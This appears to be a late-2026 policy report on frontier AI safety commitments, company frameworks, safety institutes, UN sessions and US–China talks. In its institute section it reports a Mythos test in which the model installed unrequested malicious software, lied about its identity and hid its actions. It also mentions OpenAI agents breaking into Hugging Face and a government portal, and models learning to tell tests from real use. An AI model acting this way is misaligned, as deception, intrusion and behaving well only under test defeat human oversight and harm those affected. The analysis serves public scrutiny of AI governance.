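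The total had probably changed little by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence up to 3 June, almost sixteen months after the deadline. It recorded no framework at Z.ai and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The institute did not assess the other six companies. Unless one of them has published a framework since December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories have kept this promise.

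Some of the eight have an excuse, because the commitments apply only to frontier models. Most of Inflection's staff, for example, had left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. Z.ai doesn't have that excuse, since it still builds highly capable models. It is, however, subject to Chinese rules that require security assessments before a public release. Seventeen Chinese developers also signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules mainly target content and security rather than catastrophe, and the Future of Life Institute's index describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

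### What is in the twelve frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each policy for nine elements, including thresholds and conditions for halting work. It records whether each element is present but does not grade it.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, did grade the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept, which for biological weapons could be a number of deaths.

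| Company | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
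| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Clauses II and IV call for thresholds and a willingness to halt development and deployment. At the end of 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had put all of this in writing.

The median score was 18%. The companies can reasonably object to the standard, because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from and nobody has yet worked out how to calculate the risk from a model that has not been built yet. Stelling and colleagues partly answer this objection by calculating that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

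The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. Even a company that copied all the best practices would score only 28% on analysing risk, so the whole industry seems to lack good methods. The same company would score 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%. A developer does not need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors. Yet only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

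Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, so it is hard to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research that the companies still had to do. Many promises contained phrases such as "may consider". Several companies measured their risks against their competitors' risks. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing to take more risk than its rivals.

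SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, so a reader might discount that score. The researchers disclosed the connection and published their reasons for all 780 individual scores.

For the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

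These grades are not fully independent evidence, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and background material for the section on frameworks. The institute also gives credit to companies that endorse a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe, so companies that disagree with this policy lose marks. The panel's written criticisms are more useful than the letter grades. For example, the panel noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted to go ahead.

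### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

Outsiders can read a framework but can rarely see whether employees follow it. Stelling and colleagues warn that a careful company with a short document could score worse than a careless one with a long document. Outsiders cannot tell two such companies apart without an independent audit.

Some evidence comes from individual releases. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons, so it turned on the stronger security and misuse safeguards that its framework required.

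xAI has a poorer record. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were also above the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. A month later, xAI published the final version with those thresholds removed. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but the draft no longer bound the company to do anything about the result.

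### Was Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late?

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it an experimental release. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British MPs and peers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety results on a fixed timetable.

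Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. In the spring it had said that it would provide full documentation when the model was no longer experimental.

The Seoul commitments support only part of the complaint. Clause I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and nobody has shown that Google skipped it. Clause VII requires openness with the public but sets no deadline, so a five-week delay is not a clear breach. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports that include safety evaluations, but that promise set no deadline either.

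But calling the model experimental is a weak defence, because the Seoul text has no exemption for experimental models and people were already using this one. If Google's tests had missed a danger, outside researchers would have had no report to check during the weeks when the model was spreading fastest. The lawmakers had found a gap in the commitments, even if Google had not clearly broken them.

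### Did Anthropic break its word on pausing?

Anthropic's case is more serious because it concerns clause IV. In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

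According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful developers will still build the same dangerous technology. Zhang and colleagues also quote METR's policy director, who saw the change as "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also feared a "frog-boiling effect". Without a fixed line, a company can accept a little more risk with each model and never reach a point where it obviously has to stop.

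Clause IV makes no exception for what competitors do, so a developer that would carry on with inadequate safeguards because a rival is close behind no longer accepts the clause as written. Anthropic kept its promise to be open about changes, since it announced and explained this one as the Seoul text requires. But it gave up its promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches to achieving three outcomes, the first of which is that they manage their risks effectively, and carrying on without adequate safeguards is hard to describe as another way of managing the risk.

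The argument about competitors also leaves out one purpose of a joint pledge. If sixteen companies all promise to stop under similar conditions, each has less reason to fear that it will stop alone. The Seoul pledge did not fully solve this problem, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed and nobody could verify that the signatories would comply. Still, each company that withdraws gives the rest a better excuse to do the same. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute did not assess G42 or Microsoft, the remaining two of the six companies that had conditions for halting both development and deployment.

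Anthropic has continued to hold back some releases. In the spring of 2026, soon after changing its policy, it kept Mythos, a model capable of hacking, from general release. That fits the part of clause IV about deployment. But the pledge Anthropic abandoned was about development, and it went on building more capable models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support comes with many conditions. Well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

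### What could researchers see of the White House promises?

The Seoul commitments built on eight earlier ones, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated media, public reports, research on risks to society, and the use of AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

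*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. One indicator is whether the company reports its safety evaluations, and another is whether it has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

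The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The best results were for labelling AI-generated media, at 92%, but several companies got full marks there only because they do not make models that produce images or sound. The worst results were for protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this, 17% and 23%, because it gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, most of the companies had shown no evidence of keeping this promise.

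A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Wang and colleagues used no leaks or press reports, so they could not see what companies did internally or told governments in confidence. They also could not tell whether the promises had changed what companies did.

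Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Senator Blumenthal had complained in July 2023 that these promises were not specific, and the researchers had the same difficulty deciding what "protecting children" required. Companies also assessed their own compliance. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for paying outsiders to find flaws but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

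### What can an outsider check in the promises of 2026?

Companies made two further sets of promises in 2026. At the New Delhi summit in February, leading developers, including several from India, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to test their models in more languages and cultural settings, and to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in employment. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord.

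| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Test models, protect them and report on them | Set thresholds and stop if safeguards fail | Share usage data and test in more languages | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Deadline | None for most promises | Framework by February 2025 | None | Steps due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
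| What an outsider can check | Public reports, reward schemes | Whether a framework exists and what is in it | Whether the data and test results appear | Whether each company has hired an auditor and set up its controls |
| What stays hidden | Security, private sharing of information | Whether the company obeys the framework | How far the published data represent all use | What the auditor finds, unless someone publishes it |

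The New Delhi promises are fairly easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has published the statistics, but they have almost nothing to do with frontier risk. A developer could keep both while training a model it could not control. Testing in more languages does have some safety value, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi.

The accord addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues identified in the Seoul commitments, which was that nobody independent checked whether companies followed their own rules. It also sets deadlines, whereas in Seoul only the promise to publish a framework had one. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed may hesitate to report that a model is too dangerous to continue with. CNA's list of the agreed steps includes no duty to publish the auditor's findings or promise to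 hold back a model. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the signatories had kept their word.

### Which promises became law?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This fairly describes the US federal government, but the European Union and some American states had already turned several of the Seoul promises into legal duties.

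The EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models if they sell in Europe, wherever they are based. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

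In the United States, California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, with nearly identical text, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Seoul promise | EU act and code of practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The developer gives it to the EU's AI Office; the public may see only a summary | Large developers publish it |
| Set thresholds | Measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | Describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk |
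| Follow the framework | The AI Office can check and the Commission can fine | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if the risk is too high | Signatories of the code go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria they set in advance | No such duty |

Europe therefore kept a version of clause IV, although the developer still writes the criteria. Meta refused to sign the code. Mistral signed, so it may have to give the AI Office the kind of framework it has not published. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code also covers accident reporting. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By comparison, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

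The American laws settle the question that Google and the British lawmakers argued about. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Google could no longer release a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro in California and publish the report a month later, unless it could persuade a court that an experimental release is not a deployment.

SB 53 does less to address a case like Anthropic's. A large developer must follow its published framework but may change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to exceed its own limit can therefore legally raise the limit first. The Seoul commitments similarly let companies change their approaches if they explain why.

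Companies can also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that a regulator can enforce and put them in one it is free to rewrite. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53. If a company has written only that it "may consider" a pause, a prosecutor will find it very hard to prove a violation.

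## Which lasting bodies did the summits create?

Some of the institutions that governments announced around the Bletchley and Seoul summits have lasted, including the AI safety institutes, an international network that links them, and the *International AI Safety Report*. They have lasted longer than the summits' priorities, which a new host can drop, and companies' own frameworks, which the companies can rewrite. But they depend on cooperation that governments and companies can withdraw. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, and British ministers had to negotiate to keep the institute's access.

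### How an institute gets hold of a model

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Most cannot license models, ban them or issue fines. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own in 2024.

| | British institute | American institute |
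|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Where it sits | The technology department | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce |
| Own founding law | None | None |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
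| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with no permanent head |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with each company | By agreement with each company |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

Neither institute has its own law, so ministers can reorganise or close either one. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would make the British institute more independent and the companies' agreements legally binding, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. In the United States, a House committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

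In a typical test, the company gives the institute a model before releasing it, often with some safeguards removed so that the testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

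The institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. The two governments can therefore examine some of China's best models more freely than those of allied countries' companies, which mostly keep their weights secret.

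### What changed with the names?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That autumn Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* presented the appointment as confirming the focus on national security.

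The institute continued its research on loss of control after the name change, and in July 2025 it launched a fund with its partners of about £15 million for work on alignment. The change was therefore less of a retreat from extinction risk than the new name suggested, and people worried about discrimination lost more than those worried about extinction.

The American institute survived President Trump's cancellation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and resist foreign regulation of American companies. In May 2026 its industry consortium dropped "Safety" from its name and took on promoting American AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST renames AI consortium seeks new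 members*. The centre got its present name after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence".

Its leadership was unstable too. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. ABC News reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings that embarrassed the industry, but others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Outsiders cannot judge which view is right while the test results remain private.

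The centre has continued to publish other work. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices, written with two security agencies, for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing, the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. Among other steps, a developer should confirm that it has contained the agents before they resume work, and should notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month Scale AI released 600 questions, developed with the centre, that measure how much a model helps with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* traces the partnership to February 2025, so at least one project continued through two changes of the centre's name.

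### What did a British test of Mythos add?

In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and reported that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

In a later and more worrying test, Mythos tried to install malicious software that nobody had asked for, lied about its identity and tried to hide what it had done. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly without explicit prompting.

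This is better evidence than the earlier experiments, in which researchers told a model to reach its goal at all costs, because no one prompted the behaviour. But it happened in a test with some of the usual restrictions removed, so it does not show how often a model on sale would do the same. When Anthropic publishes an alarming result about its own model, critics can call it marketing. That charge is harder to make against the institute, which has no shares to sell, although a frightening result does help it justify its budget.

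It is much harder to show that the test changed what anyone did. Eastern Eye reports that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but it identifies no change Anthropic made to Mythos. The company had already restricted the model's release in the spring and had its own test results.

In October, the British government extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, and began to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents. But WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) does not link these measures to the Mythos test. When Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced them, he pointed to OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This real breach seems to have influenced British ministers more than the laboratory test did.

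The institute's influence on companies may be easier to see over several years. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Its testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a next-generation model, according to the technology department's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute shared its findings with developers throughout, so it probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but the companies also employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent misuse.

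### Could Washington cut the British testers off?

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the September 2026 request. A senior American official said the government wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before America's partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

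Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that month that Anthropic had already withheld one model from the institute, Mythos 5.1, which it had offered only to organisations in the United States. He said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the new restriction as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

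The American argument has some merit, since a model that can find weaknesses in software could also find them in American power grids, and each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal it. But a delay could make the institute miss the weeks when a developer can still change a model before releasing it.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it remained unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were again sharing everything. He also said that a country which relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has the best-funded institute in the world but no major AI developer of its own, so its access depends on companies in another country and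 on that country's president.

### What does the international network do?

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership has been stable since then. Two months before the launch, Belfield had listed Germany and Italy as members and left out Kenya. China, India and the next two summit hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, are not members.

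In the network's first joint test, in 2024, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same kinds of test on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. This showed why cooperation was useful, since governments can hardly agree on whether a model is dangerous if they cannot get the same score for it. Members later tested models in ten languages, and then tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

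In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes this as a way to keep up with the technology, and presents public trust as a condition for wider use of AI. The United States remained a member, which was easier for an administration that disliked talk of safety once the network's official focus was measurement.

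The network completed its first guidance on good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for outside organisations that test models, and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. A tester who skips the last step may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The auditors whom companies must hire under the White House accord could use this guidance but are not required to.

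*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, also describes a paper by the French institute. That paper advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Governments have not done this for the network. They never agreed on the risk thresholds they had discussed at Seoul, so even a perfectly comparable score does not commit anyone to act.

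In 2024, Belfield hoped the network could grow into an international agency that would monitor whether countries kept to agreed safeguards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Since then, much of the practical cooperation has been between pairs of countries. In May 2026, for example, Britain and Australia agreed to share information on frontier models and exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The pact did not help when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal less than a month later, because institutes can share only the information they have.

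### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a report on the state of the science, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of researchers who write it. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The British institute provides the secretariat. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. Full editions with about 100 contributors each followed in January 2025 and February 2026, both shortly before a summit.

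The writers have the final say on the content. They record disagreement mainly by setting out in the text what different groups of researchers believe and what evidence is missing. The interim version also included a dissent from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel. He thought the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would make the report less useful to policymakers.

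The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of causing a loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. The report gave no probability of its own.

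The 2026 edition kept the judgement about existing systems but drew on more experiments. It warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use. This is a serious problem for the institutes, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation they run. The edition came out too early to cover the Hugging Face attack. Bengio's team had tried to reduce such gaps with two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

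People often compare the report with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have much less control over Bengio's. Delegates from the IPCC's member governments must agree on every sentence of each summary for policymakers. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The AI report's summary needs no such approval, so Bengio's team can work faster and keep sentences that the US or Chinese government dislikes. But a government can easily ignore a sentence it never agreed to. The United States supported the previous edition but declined to back the 2026 one, which the team published anyway.

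### How much credit do the summits deserve?

These bodies are arguably the summits' main achievement. The report still covered loss of control in the same month that governments in New Delhi endorsed a declaration without the word "risk". The institutes also gave governments their own staff who could test models, whereas in early 2023 officials mostly had to rely on what companies told them.

But Britain would probably have had an institute without a summit. Sunak's government had set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI months before Bletchley, and the institute grew out of it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes both the institute and the summit as responses to the alarm that followed ChatGPT. In the United States, Biden's executive order had already told NIST to develop ways of testing models, though the summit gave the White House a good reason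 to announce a new institute that week. The summits probably mattered more to countries such as Kenya and Singapore, which gained partners with far more experience of testing frontier models. The network and the report depended most on the summits, because both required many governments to agree at the same time.

Both now rely heavily on Britain, which coordinates the network and houses the report's secretariat. If a British government lost interest, another member could take over, but it would need money and specialists. The institutes' testing of unreleased models relies even more on the United States, as the dispute in September showed.

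None of the bodies that came out of the summits can demand a company's internal records, require a test or delay a release. The European Union's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, has some of these powers, but they come from the AI Act, which the EU had been negotiating since 2021.

An institute without powers can also make it easier for a government to put off legislation. Ritchie and colleagues observe that Britain chose to monitor the risks but did not regulate the development of frontier models. They propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems. It could require access to a model before British customers can use it, but would have little power over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory in California.

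## What do the United Nations and the US–China talks add?

A country with no frontier developers can raise the issue of AI existential risk at the United Nations, where every government has a seat, or hope that the United States and China address it themselves. The UN has held several Security Council sessions on AI since 2023 and has created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue of their own and a channel for warning each other about incidents. By early December neither the UN nor the US–China talks had produced a binding rule on frontier models.

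### What did the Security Council hear in 2023?

The 15-member Security Council can pass resolutions that legally bind every UN member. It mostly deals with wars and sanctions, but in 2004 it ordered all governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. In theory it could do something similar for AI. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so either of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, could block it.

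Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, less than four months before the Bletchley summit. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned of human extinction and said people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who later testified to the House committee on China, told members not to leave AI's development to companies alone. António Guterres, the secretary-general, wanted a new UN body for AI and said he would appoint experts to advise on it.

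According to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. China was talking about control of the technology, and the United States about governments like China's. The Security Council passed no resolution. Its guests at another session, in December 2024, included LeCun, who rejects most of Zeng's argument.

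### How an advisory body led to a scientific panel

Guterres appointed 39 experts to his advisory body in October 2023 and asked them how the world should govern AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. It contains little about extinction. The experts were more concerned that most of the world had no say in how AI is governed. They found that 118 countries, most of them developing ones, belonged to none of the seven international AI initiatives they examined outside the UN.

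*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, does not recommend an agency with powers of inspection, but says governments might need one if the risks become more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime it proposes, among other things, a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN.

World leaders promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they attached to a wider UN pact in September 2024. The following August, the General Assembly adopted a resolution setting the terms for both (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*).

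The panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. It must publish a yearly evidence summary that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do, and it may not deal with military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel and the report will probably cover much of the same research. Unlike the report, the panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly. The panel has also commented on loss of control, calling for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

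The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, about a week before that attack. Any UN member could take part. The General Assembly had set a broad list of topics, including skills, human rights, open-source software and human oversight of AI systems, but not extinction. Swissinfo reported that Albert Rösti, whose government will host the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, told the meeting that AI governance had to put people at the centre. The dialogue's only required output is a summary by its co-chairs, so governments take on no new obligations by attending.

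### What did Altman and Amodei ask the Council for?

The Security Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, with the French foreign minister in the chair. By then it had an actual attack to discuss, in which agents tested by Altman's company broke into Hugging Face. Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, were both in the room.

Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, according to WAM's *AI leaders urge UN safeguards to maintain human control over advanced systems* (2026). He also said "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack, as he expected more attacks to come from closed, proprietary systems and thought open models, which anyone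 can run cheaply, would be the best defence.

Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what developers do, and international reporting of serious incidents.

A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would change little in law, because a treaty in force since 1975 already forbids countries to develop biological weapons by any method. But the treaty has no inspectors, so Amodei's request for verification would matter more than the ban. Governments would also find that request the hardest to accept, because someone would have to inspect American and Chinese laboratories.

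Ed Miliband, now Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not leave it to companies to prevent a catastrophe, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He said each government should build its own expertise and international cooperation should be limited to sharing good practice. The US position ruled out any binding resolution on frontier AI. News reports of the session mention no joint statement.

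### What did the US and China announce in September?

US and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, but the meeting produced no public results. The new talks began the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said officials had held a "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and the White House published its account late the next day.

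The two governments describe nearly the same agreement in different words. The American version below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese version comes from the ministries and from Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the two sides should discuss next.

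| | White House | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Officials go on saying "artificial intelligence" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
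| Next exchange | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
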